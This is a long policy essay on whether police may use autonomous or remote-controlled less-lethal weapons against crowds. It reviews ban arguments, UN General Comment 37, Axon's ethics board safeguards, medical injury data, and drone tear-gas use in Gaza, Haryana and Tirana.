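But the third step shows only that machines will make mistakes, and officers make them too. To justify a ban, its supporters must also show that machines make more mistakes or worse ones. People can measure how often software misreads a crowd, and the answer may change as the software improves. Some of the predictions already look dated. In 2014 Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a machine that could talk someone down, and it said much the same in 2025, yet software now holds long, fluent conversations with people in distress, though it may not be able to calm a violent protester. In 2014 Human Rights Watch also thought it a remote possibility that robots would be able to restrain people, but Nexwise now sells a robot dog for this purpose.

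The fourth step has a different problem. Good officers are also adaptable and hard to predict, and we accept this partly because they can explain themselves and be punished. The step is therefore weak without the separate argument about who is accountable for an injury.

As a fallback, Human Rights Watch's 2014 report appealed to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying precautions when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. More than 270 scientists had by then signed a letter doubting that the technology would ever be good enough. The principle has some force for less-lethal weapons too, since the loss of an eye is irreversible. But it better supports keeping such machines away from crowds until someone has tested them properly than banning them regardless of the results.

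### Why a machine's decision might be an indignity

Human Rights Watch says its dignity objection is to the process behind the force and would remain even if the machines made no errors. The argument is that everyone has inherent worth, and anyone about to harm a person must take that worth into account. Only a being that understands what a human life means can do this, and software only matches sensor readings to a profile. A person it selects for force has therefore suffered an indignity, even if a thoughtful officer would have selected the same person.

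Human Rights Watch makes the argument about killing, and it applies less obviously to a bruise. Suppose two protesters have the same bruise on the thigh. One was hit by an officer who barely looked before firing, the other by a weapon whose software had correctly detected that she was about to throw a bottle at someone's head. The officer could have considered the first protester as a person and didn't bother, which seems more disrespectful than anything a machine can do.

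The best reply concerns the police force's policy rather than the single shot. The careless officer broke a rule that somebody must think about each person before hurting them, so the first protester can complain that the officer owed her this. The second protester can't make that complaint against anyone, because her police force dropped the rule and decided in advance that nobody would think about her or anyone else in the square.

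This argument explains how a well-aimed shot by software can wrong someone in a way that a careless human shot does not, but it doesn't show that the wrong is large. If machines blinded fewer people than officers do, a government would have to weigh the indignity of being shot by a machine against the additional people officers would blind, and many protesters might prefer the lower risk of blindness. People already accept speed cameras that fine them automatically. Deliberate pain is more serious than a fine and less serious than death, and the argument gets weaker as the injury gets milder. At protests, it supports a ban most strongly when the machines are no safer than officers.

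A second version is about how the force looks to the people it is used on. Crowley quotes a 2014 report by Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings. Heyns wrote that using unmanned systems on striking mine workers, "even if less lethal", could easily come across as less than human treatment. The example was realistic, because that year the South African company Desert Wolf said that a mining house had ordered 25 of its Skunk drones, which fire pepper balls, dye markers or solid plastic balls at crowds.

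Heyns's objection covers piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, so it could support a ban as broad as EFF's. But the objection depends on how people feel when a drone fires at them. That may vary widely, and some people might find a line of armed officers more degrading.

In a third version of the argument, Amnesty says that policing depends on trust between officers and the public, and that autonomous weapons make contact between them impersonal where trust matters most. A remote-controlled gun on a tower seems to do the same, but Amnesty would allow one under certain conditions. Unless the human operator restores enough of the relationship, Amnesty's reasoning would also justify banning remote-controlled guns.

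### Cheap force

Police hold back from using force partly because officers may get hurt, there may not be enough of them, and some may refuse. Machines reduce all three constraints, so opponents expect police to use force more often with them.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2014 that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, but a ruler with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about that. A remote pilot can still refuse, but the ruler needs far fewer pilots than officers. According to the Skunk's maker, one operator can fly several of the drones in formation. Each carries up to 4,000 balls and can fire 80 a second. Riot-control drones can also be cheap. Police in the Indian city of Lucknow reportedly paid about £6,400 apiece for five drones that could each carry two kilograms of pepper spray.

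A government may be able to deter protests without firing. Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who expects that the threat of automated violence could keep people off the streets even if a ruler used such violence sparingly.

These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, as does the opposing prediction that operators who are out of danger will wait longer before firing. Both could be right, since each operator might fire less readily than a frightened officer would, while commanders might send machines to many protests where they would never have risked a fight. None of these organizations offers a count of discharges per protest before and after a police force bought its machines, which would help to settle the question.

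### From emergencies to protests

The last argument is that police will buy a machine for rare emergencies and then use it on crowds. Once they own it, each extra use adds little expense, and rules that might prevent this are often missing or easy to change. EFF notes that military equipment such as surveillance balloons has come to be used in the United States, and it fears that armed drones for responding to school shootings will make such drones seem normal in other police work.

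Documented examples give some support to the concern that the uses of these machines expand over time. In 2011 the sheriff's office in Montgomery County, Texas, used a federal homeland security grant to buy a ShadowHawk drone, initially for surveillance only. About seven months later, the chief deputy said the office was considering equipping it with rubber bullets and tear gas. In 2009 the Israeli army had a prototype robot that sprayed tear gas. The army intended it for raids and stressed that the technology would not be effective for dispersing riots. By 2022 the army was using a different machine to fire gas by remote control into the Aroub camp.

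None of these is a complete case. Crowley reports no gas or bullets fired from the Texas drone, and the Israeli example involves two separate machines. Lucknow's police and Desert Wolf intended their drones for crowds from the start, so the clearest crowd-control drones didn't spread from another setting. By late 2015, though, nobody had reported the Lucknow drones in use.

There is better evidence that the technology as a whole went from being marketed to being used on crowds. *Report 119k people hurt by riot control weapons since 2015* (Selsky, 2023), published less than eight years after Crowley's presentation, describes a study by Physicians for Human Rights and a network of civil liberties groups. The study listed tear gas dropped from drones among alarming developments in crowd control.

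Export law did little to slow this down. South Africa's government told Crowley that it could not control sales of the Skunk, because Desert Wolf sold the drone without its ammunition or barrels, which buyers added themselves, and the aircraft was too limited to count as missile technology.

Where the law doesn't address the question, EFF thinks that whether American police arm their drones now depends on what manufacturers promise. It points to Skydio, which supplies entire drone fleets to some police departments. Many people had believed that Skydio would bar the military from arming its drones. In 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had "gotten some things wrong", and that it was misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to write such bans.

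EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict its customers. That goes a little beyond what Bry said, since he was asked about the military, not the police. But EFF is still right on its main point, that a company can drop its own rule during an interview and voters have no say in it. Crowley had a similar experience with the Austrian company Schiebel. In 2015 it told him that it had never promoted its S-100 drone for spreading tear gas, but five years earlier an interview with its chairman had listed that use.

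This is why EFF wants to ban buying the machines as well as using them. A ban on use alone would depend on a commander's restraint when the drone is ready and a crowd is throwing bottles, while a ban on purchases would leave the commander without a drone to use. It would also leave police without one when they face an armed person whom they might otherwise shoot, the situation Axon's first proposal was meant to address. A city could instead buy armed drones for such emergencies and forbid their use at protests. EFF expects limits of that kind to fail, and the use of gas at Aroub, where the army had spoken only of sponge rounds, is a reason to take that concern seriously.

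## The case for requiring a person to authorize each use of force

Under the third view, police may use a machine to deliver force, but an identified person must decide on every shot, release or shock. The Hebron gun and Axon's Taser drone could qualify, because a soldier or pilot decides when to fire them. A robot dog that fires its net on its own could not qualify, even if a police chief had approved its use for the day.

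### A judgment that someone must answer for

The argument starts from the rule that force must be necessary and proportionate at the moment police use it. If a man throws a bottle at a police line and then kneels to help a friend who has fallen, a machine instructed to fire at anyone who throws a bottle would still shoot him.

In war, soldiers may generally attack people for being enemy fighters, so a commander can approve a whole class of targets in advance. Police have no such class of targets. When a protester throws a bottle, they have a reason to consider force against him, but they must still assess him individually before using it.

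The argument so far shows only that the decision must be fresh. Software could check the man's posture a tenth of a second before firing, and might do it better than a tired officer. The case for a human decision also depends on responsibility. The Human Rights Committee requires those who use force to be accountable for each use. An officer who fired can tell investigators what she saw and why she thought nothing milder would work, and they can discipline her if she was careless. If a machine made the choice, the commander who switched it on can explain why he deployed it, but not why this man deserved to be hit. The machine's log might help investigators by showing a raised arm and a 93% probability of a throw, but there would still be no person who judged that he should be hit.

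This version of the argument doesn't depend on machines making more mistakes than people, so better software would not refute it. Its weakness is that a legislature could make the police chief liable for everything the machine does, which would give the injured man someone to sue. Rejecting that solution requires the dignity argument for a ban, and anyone who found that argument unconvincing may not be convinced here either.

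### Heyns on drones and police officers

Christof Heyns, the human rights lawyer whose objection to machine decisions Morris quoted, had been developing this argument for years before he helped write it into a United Nations text. In 2014 he presented his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the General Assembly. One of its four topics was less-lethal and unmanned weapons in law enforcement.

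Heyns started from the duties of police, who are supposed to use the least force that the circumstances require and to help people in need. In UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, he said that machines under remote control "can hardly do" this, and that weapons whose computers decide on force make the problem worse. He also thought that questions about armed drones in war become more pressing in ordinary policing. In the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop*, he said that a state's relationship with people under its protection is very different from its relationship with its enemies.

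Human authorization would meet only part of this objection, because a pilot who decides responsibly whether to release gas still can't carry an injured protester out of it. Heyns was therefore more sceptical of remote control than the middle view requires. Common Dreams' *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (2014) quotes him asking whether remote-controlled weapons should count as lawful in policing as readily as in war. He didn't object to all automation, however. He thought a machine's autonomy could enhance a person's own if the person kept meaningful control, and that this greater control should bring higher standards of responsibility.

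Heyns was also wary of the label "less lethal". In his 2014 report, he warned that officers might rely on it and then fail to ask whether they had used more force than they needed. At an event that year hosted by WILPF, a women's peace organization, he urged campaigners to widen their debate beyond lethal weapons in war to include less-lethal autonomous weapons used outside it. Heyns (2017) explained that an autonomous weapon is a platform that can carry any weapon, and suggested dropping "lethal" from the usual name so that it would cover policing too.

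### How the ban lost the words "less-lethal"

Heyns was rapporteur, or lead drafter, for the UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on peaceful assembly. According to the Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019), when it discussed his paragraph on drones and autonomous weapons on November 7, 2019, Heyns announced that the word "meaningful" had been added before "human intervention". The draft therefore banned systems that could use lethal or less-lethal force on people at an assembly without meaningful human intervention. He added that the paragraph did not bar drones, which might be tolerable in a hostage situation, for example, but that there was strong opposition to dropping tear gas on assemblies from helicopters.

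In a short debate, one member, Zyberi, was unsure which existing weapons counted as fully autonomous. Another, Sancin, asked the Committee to write that police "shall never" use them, instead of "should never". Heyns agreed and raised the question of who would be accountable when a robot made a mistaken decision, but said the Committee was not yet well placed to give detailed guidance. In the summary, nobody explained what would make an intervention meaningful.

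That session produced Heyns's revised draft of *General comment No. 37* (2019). Governments, academics and campaigners then sent 122 submissions, and the Committee adopted its final text in July 2020. The Committee hardly changed the wording on remote control, but it narrowed the ban and two related rules.

| Subject | Draft of November 2019 | Text of July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Force covered by the ban on fully autonomous systems | "lethal or less-lethal force" | "lethal force" |
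| Human role that takes a system outside the ban | "meaningful human intervention once a system has been deployed" | Same |
| Remote-controlled weapons | Use only with "great caution"; the state is fully responsible | Same |
| Bullets subject to the same threshold as firearms | Rubber-coated or plastic | Rubber-coated metal |
| Report after an injury | Reasons, effectiveness and consequences, plus how police made the decision and tried to avoid force | Reasons, effectiveness and consequences |

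The adopted ban, most naturally read, covers only machines that can kill. The Committee had the wider wording in front of it but chose the narrower one. Its reasons are unclear. UN Geneva's *Second reading of draft general comment on the right of peaceful assembly* mentions a request, in one submission, that the comment create no additional legal obligations for states. The Committee might have seen a ban on robots that fire nets as a new obligation, but that is a guess.

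The narrower ban may still cover some machines that police would call less lethal, because its phrase "can be used" seems to refer to a system's capabilities. If a weapon is a platform, as Heyns understands it, a turret that accepts both sponge rounds and live ammunition could fall under the ban even when police load only sponge rounds. A net-firing robot outside the ban would still have to meet the general rules on force, and police who used one would struggle to show who was accountable for each net it fired.

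The words "once a system has been deployed" imply that command authorization alone is not enough, because a commander can't satisfy the rule by approving the machine in the morning and leaving it to work. But the Committee did not require authorization of each discharge. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which appeared the same month, argued for "meaningful human control" because "control" is stronger and broader than "intervention", and "meaningful" makes the control substantive rather than superficial. An officer with a stop button might intervene once in an afternoon, for good reasons, while the machine fired all its other shots without anyone's approval. It is unclear whether that would be enough for the Committee.

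The Committee warns that remote control may escalate tensions. It says police "should" use it only with great caution but "must" never use the fully autonomous weapons it bans, so the first rule reads more like advice and the second like an obligation. Both rules come from the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant, which doesn't mention robots. Lawyers can cite the comment as the leading interpretation of Article 21, but governments can dispute it.

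The talks on military weapons may not fill the gap. In a September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged governments to adopt a draft text that combined prohibitions and regulations with an emphasis on the human role. But that text concerns lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2016 passage extracted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection from UN reports, Heyns warned that other UN bodies did not deal with domestic policing as the Human Rights Council could. If the Council ignored these weapons, he wrote, there would be "a clear protection gap".

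### The ethics board's safeguards

Axon's former ethics board worked out in much more detail what human authorization might require. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) sets out the safeguards the board had drafted for a trial of the Taser drone. The nine members who resigned wrote it with the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school that had staffed the board.

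The board wrote these rules for the narrow version of the drone, which already excluded crowd control at protests. The fullest plan for human-authorized force by machine was therefore designed for confronting one dangerous person, and police would presumably need stricter rules to use such a machine in a crowd.

The board ruled out autonomous weapons and standing instructions, such as telling the drone to fire on every suspect who holds a gun. It required a human to decide on each use of the Taser. Even then, a firing lock would prevent the operator from shooting until a supervisor had confirmed that the shot complied with law and policy. For instance, if the policy allowed the Taser only against armed people, the supervisor would have to confirm that the suspect was armed.

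Operators also had to be at the scene and, unless it would endanger them, have a direct line of sight to both the drone and the suspect. These requirements would have excluded the plan for distant pilots that Axon announced a few weeks later, and they would exclude Mithril's pilots in Austin.

Before any police force could use the drone, elected legislators would have to authorize it and the force would have to adopt a written policy. All but one board member supported requiring legislators' approval; the dissenter thought an internal policy was enough. Ryan Calo, a law professor and former board member, justified the requirement in a Policing Project press release (2023) by saying that residents, rather than companies or police, should decide what robots do in their communities.

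The other safeguards were as follows.

- The drone could not carry firearms or other weapons designed to kill. It would have to be accurate in different kinds of weather, resist hacking, have controls against misfires and targeting errors, and display the name of the police agency.
- Independent auditors would publicly test any aiming software for racial and other bias.
- Each agency's policy would forbid every use that it did not expressly allow. Officers would have to try to de-escalate before using force, unless the suspect posed an imminent threat to others.
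- The drone would film every incident from start to finish, even if nobody fired. Police would publish details and video of each use on an online portal, and Axon would not sell the drone where local law prohibited such a portal.
- Axon would collect data on accuracy and on how often police used force, and share it with researchers and the public.
- A supervisor or an independent body would investigate each use and publish a report.
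- Operators would train in flying and firing around wind, obstacles and bystanders, in the law and the agency's policy, and in de-escalation from a distance.
- Axon would vet its customers, limit the trial to the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and disable or take back drones that a customer misused.

### Why eight members still voted no

The board then voted on the assumption that Axon would adopt all of these controls, and still rejected the trial by eight votes to four. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, the departing members said they had been firm about the controls because they knew the company might go ahead anyway.

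The four members in favour pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the past year. They thought the safeguards reduced the dangers enough to justify trying the drone in a few cities. For some of them, the requirement that legislators approve it was particularly important.

The eight members who opposed the trial accepted that the drone might save lives, but doubted that police would follow the rules. A written policy does nothing unless someone enforces it, and officers already used Tasers in ways their departments prohibited. American law often shields officers from lawsuits, and when an officer loses one, the employer almost always pays. The board had designed the trial for an ideal agency, but the country has about 18,000 agencies, and some are very badly run. Vetting customers would not solve this, because Axon would be vetting departments, not the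 people they hire. A study in Florida found that, in any given year, nearly 1,100 officers working for police agencies in the state had previously been fired by a department. Some members also worried that spending on weapons would displace other responses, such as sending someone other than police to a person in a mental health crisis.

Members also disagreed about Axon's influence on the market. Some thought a careful company that entered the market first might set a high standard for its competitors, while others thought it might create demand that less careful companies would meet.

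The board also considered whether a new less-lethal weapon replaces guns or adds to the total amount of force. A review that Axon paid for found three studies that tried to measure the effect of handheld Tasers. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received them, with no fall in the use of firearms, though incidents decreased after Axon changed its training materials. In the United Kingdom, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but the researchers had not assigned the weapons at random, and more aggressive officers may have signed up first. Las Vegas officers replaced more serious force with Tasers, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger. These studies are thin evidence about drones, but the two of real policing give some reason to doubt that a Taser drone would mainly replace guns.

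The minority's argument is much weaker at a protest, because police there rarely have to choose between a drone and a gun. The majority's argument is just as strong, at least in the United States. A country with better police oversight might answer it more easily, but there would also be fewer deaths for the drone to prevent. Friedman and colleagues cite 11 police killings in a year in Germany and three in England and Wales.

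### Objections from both sides

People who favor more automation object that a human decision adds delay and error. With the firing lock, a suspect may drop the knife or stab someone while the supervisor is still confirming that the suspect is holding it, so the approval can be out of date before the darts leave the drone. Human operators can also be angry, prejudiced or bored.

Delay matters less at most protests than it does in a school with a gunman. If an operator takes five seconds too long to decide about a man who threw a bottle, usually nobody fires, which is the legally preferred outcome in doubtful cases. Delay does more harm when several people are kicking someone on the ground, but a sponge round fired from a drone is a poor remedy because it may hit the victim.

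Human error is a more serious objection, but designers can add software that can refuse a shot even if a person must approve each one. Suppose an operator would wrongly fire at one harmless person in ten, and the software would wrongly allow a shot at one in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, requiring both to agree would reduce the rate to one in a hundred, though it would also block some justified shots. If the operator fired whenever the software allowed it, the rate would return to one in ten.

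Critics of this requirement worry that human approval will be a formality. An operator who approves target after target from a list made by software is barely deciding anything, but the police and the manufacturer can both say that a person was in charge. The operator may then take the blame for a shot they had no real chance to judge. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. The ethics board noted research on military drones suggesting that people who decide in teams may feel less personally responsible. Its own firing lock would have split each decision between two people, each of whom could assume that the other had checked.

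A defender of the middle view can reply that sham approval is a reason to insist on real approval. This is fair, but it assumes that somebody outside the control room can tell the two apart and will act on the difference. The board's plan required two people, a direct view of the suspect, complete video and a public investigation, and most of its members still didn't trust American police departments to enforce those rules.

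## Are riot weapons safer when a machine delivers them?

Police fired rubber bullets and tear gas from the ground for decades before anyone mounted them on drones, so doctors have learned a lot about how these weapons injure people. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same weapon handheld and mounted on a machine. The next best approach is to identify what causes the worst injuries, ask which of those causes a machine could remove, and check the answer against the few places where police and soldiers have used drones on crowds.

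### What doctors have counted

Most of the figures come from work by Rohini Haar, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, and her co-authors. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, by Haar, Iacopino and colleagues (2017), pooled 26 usable studies of rubber and plastic bullets, bean bag rounds and similar projectiles. The studies covered 1,984 people, of whom 53 died and 300 suffered permanent disabilities, mostly lost sight or serious damage to the abdomen.

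*Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) did the same for tear gas and pepper spray. The 31 studies it reviewed covered 5,131 injured people, of whom two died and 58 suffered permanent disabilities. Twenty-three people had lasting asthma or other breathing problems, 14 had lasting psychiatric symptoms, and three lost a limb.

*Lethal in Disguise 2* (2023), by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO) and Physicians for Human Rights, updated both counts. Haar was also a lead writer of this report. Both groups campaign against the misuse of these weapons, but the counts below come from published medical studies.

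| Weapon | When the studies appeared | Studies | People in them | Died | Permanently disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectiles | 1990–2017 | 26 | 1,984 | 53 | 300 |
| Projectiles | 2016–2021 | 19 | 2,190 | 12 | 945 |
| Irritants | 1990–2015 | 31 | 5,131 | 2 | 58 |
| Irritants | 2015–2022 | 41 | 119,113 | 14 | 19 |

Most of the jump in disabilities from projectiles comes from Kashmir, where Indian police fire metal birdshot, a hunting load of tiny pellets, at crowds. People hit by it make up 1,669 of the 2,190. The huge rise for irritants occurred because three of the newer papers drew on large databases, such as poison centre records, and supplied 104,940 of the people.

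Studies of single cities are much smaller. Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman (2021), in *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles*, described 14 patients who came to one trauma center within 48 hours during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. *Health issues and healthcare utilization among adults who reported exposure* surveyed people who said they had been exposed to tear gas in Portland, Oregon, where officers used chemical munitions more than 20 times on some nights in 2020. People with bad symptoms were probably more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence of what harm tear gas can cause than of how often it causes it.

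### Why these figures don't give the risk of a hit

Rubber bullets almost certainly kill much less than 2.7% of the people they hit. That figure comes from dividing 53 deaths by 1,984 people whose injuries were recorded in a medical study, and people who go home with a bruise usually aren't included.

One of the 26 studies covered 17 people, all of whom died. Another covered 154 people, all permanently disabled, and a third covered 612, of whom one died. An average across these studies depends as much on which doctors wrote papers as on how dangerous the bullets are.

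Suppose police hit 4,000 people with riot projectiles, and 200 of them go to a hospital that later publishes its records. Two of those patients die, and no one else does. The death rate is 1% among the published patients but 0.05% among everyone hit. To find out whether machines are safer than officers, researchers would need the death rate among everyone hit by each, but they can't calculate it because they don't know how many people police hit. According to Haar's projectile review, most countries do not legally require police to collect data on injuries from these projectiles.

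Although the percentages overstate how dangerous a single hit is, the totals understate how many people these weapons hurt. Some injured people avoid hospitals because they fear arrest or can't pay, and some deaths are never reported in medical journals. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights state that metal rounds caused all 12 deaths in the newer projectile studies. But their report also describes Thembekile Fana and Mthokozisi Ntumba, whom South African police killed with rubber balls in 2018 and 2021, so the 12 deaths can't include theirs.

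In the 2017 review, about 1.1% of the people injured by irritants suffered a permanent disability. That figure depends heavily on one American poison-control study of pepper spray, which accounted for more than 3,600 of the injured people and recorded no permanent injuries. Without that study, the figure rises to about 4%.

A few studies of tear gas do count everyone exposed. Dimitroglou, Rachiotis and Hadjichristodoulou (2015), in *Exposure to the Riot Control Agent CS and Potential Health Effects*, reviewed research on CS, the most common tear gas, and found that 12% to 40% of exposed people developed symptoms or injuries. The range is wide partly because exposure can mean anything from smelling the gas across a street to being sprayed in the face.

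### Which injuries better aim could prevent

The harm a projectile does depends heavily on where it hits the body. In Haar's projectile review, 261 of 310 eye injuries (84%) ended in permanent blindness, while seven of 738 arm and leg injuries (about 1%) ended in permanent disability. Hits to the head and neck caused 26 of the 53 deaths, and hits to the chest and abdomen caused about 15 more. A gun that reliably hit the thigh would prevent most of the deaths and nearly all of the blindness, as long as police shot no more people than before.

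Leg shots can still injure or kill. Most of the muscle and bone injuries to the limbs needed professional treatment, and one person died after air entered the bloodstream through a knee wound and travelled to the lungs.

There is also decent evidence that the shooter is a large part of the problem. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights cite ballistic tests in which newer rounds were precise enough to stay within the lower third of the body at their intended range. They also cite an experiment with the FN 303, a compressed-air launcher, in which stress made shooters significantly less accurate. Assisted aiming, as on the Hebron guns, is meant to correct the shooter's inaccuracy.

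Software could also enforce firing distance. A sponge round should travel at least 10 to 15 metres before it hits anyone, because it is moving too fast at closer range, and it is effective only out to about 50 metres. Eight of the 26 studies in Haar's review noted that police had fired from closer than they should have or linked the distance to the severity of the injury. An officer in a scuffle can't measure 15 metres, but a designer could fit the gun with a rangefinder and keep it from firing when the target is too close.

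In Bogotá in November 2019, a police captain fired a bean bag round that hit Dilan Cruz, an 18-year-old protester, in the back of the head. Cruz died two days later. The round was unmodified and met the manufacturer's specification. If the captain was aiming lower, a steadier gun might have saved Cruz's life.

All of this supports the case for machines, but it applies to fewer injuries than it seems to. Most of the recent blindness comes from cartridges that nobody can aim, because they release from two rubber balls to hundreds of metal pellets at once, which spread out in flight however steady the gun is. These cartridges caused 82% of the injuries and deaths in the newer projectile studies, and 1,511 of the 1,575 eye injuries. The problem goes well beyond Kashmir. Chilean police fired cartridges of 12 hard pellets during the 2019 protests, and studies recorded 182 eye injuries there in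 under two months. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* describes years of eye injuries in a rich country with well-funded police. A police force would blind far fewer people by giving up these cartridges than by buying a better gun mount, and it would save money.

Even a single projectile can miss its aim point because the target moves while it is in the air. One maker of pepper balls advertises a speed of 320 feet per second and a range of 150 feet. At that range the ball is in the air for about half a second, long enough for someone to duck and be hit in the face by a shot aimed at their chest. Software can predict where a walking person will be, but it can't do much to predict a sudden flinch.

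Drones also fire from a worse angle. An officer on the ground can see a protester's legs, but from directly overhead, the head and shoulders hide most of the body, so the parts police most need to avoid become the easiest to hit. A pilot aiming for a thigh would have to fly low and off to one side, where other people would get in the way. The angle creates the same problem for Taser darts, which have penetrated skulls and destroyed eyes. A person whose muscles lock also cannot break their fall, and other people in a crowd may trample them.

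Better aim also does not protect a person whom police should not have shot at all. Ntumba was a 35-year-old civil servant leaving a doctor's office in Johannesburg when police chasing student protesters shot him at close range. And if the shooter wants to hit someone in the face, better aim makes the injury more likely. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights reviewed a study of the 2019 protests in Iraq, which found that security forces had apparently aimed tear gas canisters at people's heads on purpose.

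### Canisters, closed spaces and panic

Tear gas hurts people in at least three ways, and accuracy matters differently for each.

One danger is the impact of the canister itself. In Haar and colleagues' irritant review, 27% of the injuries from the impact of a canister or other munition were severe, compared with about 9% of all injuries. In the newer studies, all 14 people who died had been hit in the head by a canister. Those canisters seem to have been heavy military ones, fired straight at people. Police are not supposed to fire canisters this way, and a drone that only drops them can't. This may be the best safety argument for tear-gas drones.

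The harm also depends on the dose, meaning how concentrated the gas is and how long someone breathes it. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights give an estimate that CS can kill at 140 milligrams per cubic metre if a person breathes it for ten minutes. In the middle of the cloud from a grenade set off outdoors, the concentration briefly reaches 2,000 to 5,000 milligrams per cubic metre. People survive because the cloud thins out and they get away from it. Indoors, the gas may not thin out and people may not get away. In one of the two deaths in the 2017 irritant review, a man in Bahrain stopped breathing after someone fired CS into his home. Dimitroglou and colleagues also linked life-threatening and long-term effects to enclosed spaces.

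A drone could make tear gas safer if its pilot used the camera to check for open exits and for wind blowing toward a school. It could also increase the danger, because it can reach courtyards, alleys and rooftops that an officer behind a police line can't. One drone can also carry several canisters, and canisters that land close together raise the dose.

Finally, tear gas can cause stampedes. Haar and colleagues left stampedes out of their main count, which has two deaths, but they listed four that tear gas had set off: at a stadium in Egypt in 2015, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zimbabwe in 2014, and in South Africa in 2001. At least 89 people died in them, so panic may well kill far more people than the chemical or the canister. People know which way to run when gas comes from a line of police, but when it comes from overhead they may not, and people from opposite ends of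 a square may run into each other.

An officer who is present when someone is hurt can call an ambulance or give first aid. In seven of the 26 projectile studies, delays in reaching medical care made injuries worse. A police force that replaced officers with drones would need another way to get help to injured people quickly.

### Gaza, 2018

According to *Lethal in Disguise 2*, Israeli forces were the first confirmed to have used drones against demonstrators. They used at least three types during the 2018 Gaza border protests. The Cyclone dropped light aluminium cartridges that burned up after release. A second type sprayed gas from the aircraft itself, like an aerosol can. A third dropped rubber grenades with metal tops, which gave off gas as they fell.

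The tear-gas drone that Israeli security forces use carries a camera and can release its capsules one at a time or all together, so its operator could see something of what was below and hold back some of the gas. There is no sign that software chose where to release it.

The gas still reached people who posed no threat. A foreign correspondent saw a drone drop tear gas on a communal tent about 500 metres inside Gaza, where women and children were sitting apart from the protest. A United Nations commission of inquiry found that a drone had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital.

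We don't know why this happened. The wind may have carried the canisters, the operators may not have recognized the tent and the hospital, or they may have recognized them and gone ahead. Better hardware would help only in the first case, and better cameras or software might help in the second. In the third, the drone did what the operators wanted. In all three, the drone's reach was part of the problem, because a tent half a kilometre from the fence is normally out of range of an officer with a launcher.

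Nobody can say how many people the drones injured. Israeli forces killed about 200 Palestinians with live ammunition and injured thousands during the same protests, and the drone injuries can't be separated from that total. Gaza is also a poor test of whether drones replace worse weapons, because soldiers there used both drones and live ammunition.

Drones then spread from the army to the police. In January 2022, Israeli police used them against citizens for the first time, at a demonstration by Bedouin in the Negev desert. That spring, police used drones in response to riots at the Al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem. Photographs showed worshippers, including children and elderly people, fleeing in all directions as several capsules fell among them.

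INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights concluded that the risks of these drones were still unclear and called for a moratorium on armed drones at protests until there is more evidence. They also doubted that police could use the drones proportionately. The Gaza and Jerusalem incidents are good grounds for that doubt, though they involve one country's forces in an unusually violent conflict.

### The Haryana border, 2024

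Indian police had been preparing for years to use drones against crowds. Besides the pepper-spray drones in Lucknow, a national riot-control force planned to bring at least one tear-gas drone to the farmers' protests in Delhi in January 2021, according to press reports cited in *Lethal in Disguise 2*.

In February 2024 farmers again set out for Delhi, and police in the state of Haryana stopped them at the Shambhu crossing on the border with Punjab. Indian news outlets showed police drones dropping tear gas shells on the farmers. Some of the farmers responded by flying kites, hoping to tangle the strings in the rotors. Officials in Punjab complained that Haryana's drones had crossed into their state, which a drone, unlike a police line, can do by accident.

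It is unclear how many of the injured farmers the drones hurt, because police were also firing gas and pellets from the ground. It is also unclear how close the shells landed to the people the operators aimed at. The gas dropped from the drones did not make the farmers go home, and they stayed camped at the border long afterwards.

### Tirana, 2026

On November 28, 2026, Albania's Independence Day, thousands of people gathered in Tirana to demand that Prime Minister Edi Rama resign, and clashed with police (ABC News, *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital*, 2026). Police used water cannon and grenades from the ground. They also dropped tear gas from drones, for the first time in Albania, according to *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (Sula, 2026).

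The evidence that drones dropped gas is fairly good, but less independent than the number of headlines suggests, because some reports may rest on the same few clips. Oslobođenje's *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026), published that afternoon, relied on footage from social media. Telegraf's *Pogledajte kako je policija u Tirani na demonstrante bacala suzavac IZ DRONOVA!* (2026) presented video the next day. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, wrote only that police had "probably" used drones to drop gas grenades.

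The tear gas that police dropped from drones did not clear the centre of Tirana. 24 Orë reported that smoke covered Skanderbeg Square and that protesters were still there at five o'clock (*Tymi mbulon sheshin “Skënderbej”, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët*, 2026). They regrouped there and moved on to the city hall, where some beat on the windows with sticks and police again used gas and water (24 Orë, *Protestuesit zhvendosen drejt Bashkisë së Tiranës, policia ndërhyn me gaz lotsjellës*, 2026). If the aim was to disperse people, it is hard to call the drones effective. These events don't show that the drones made the crowd angrier, though, because police were using other weapons at the same time.

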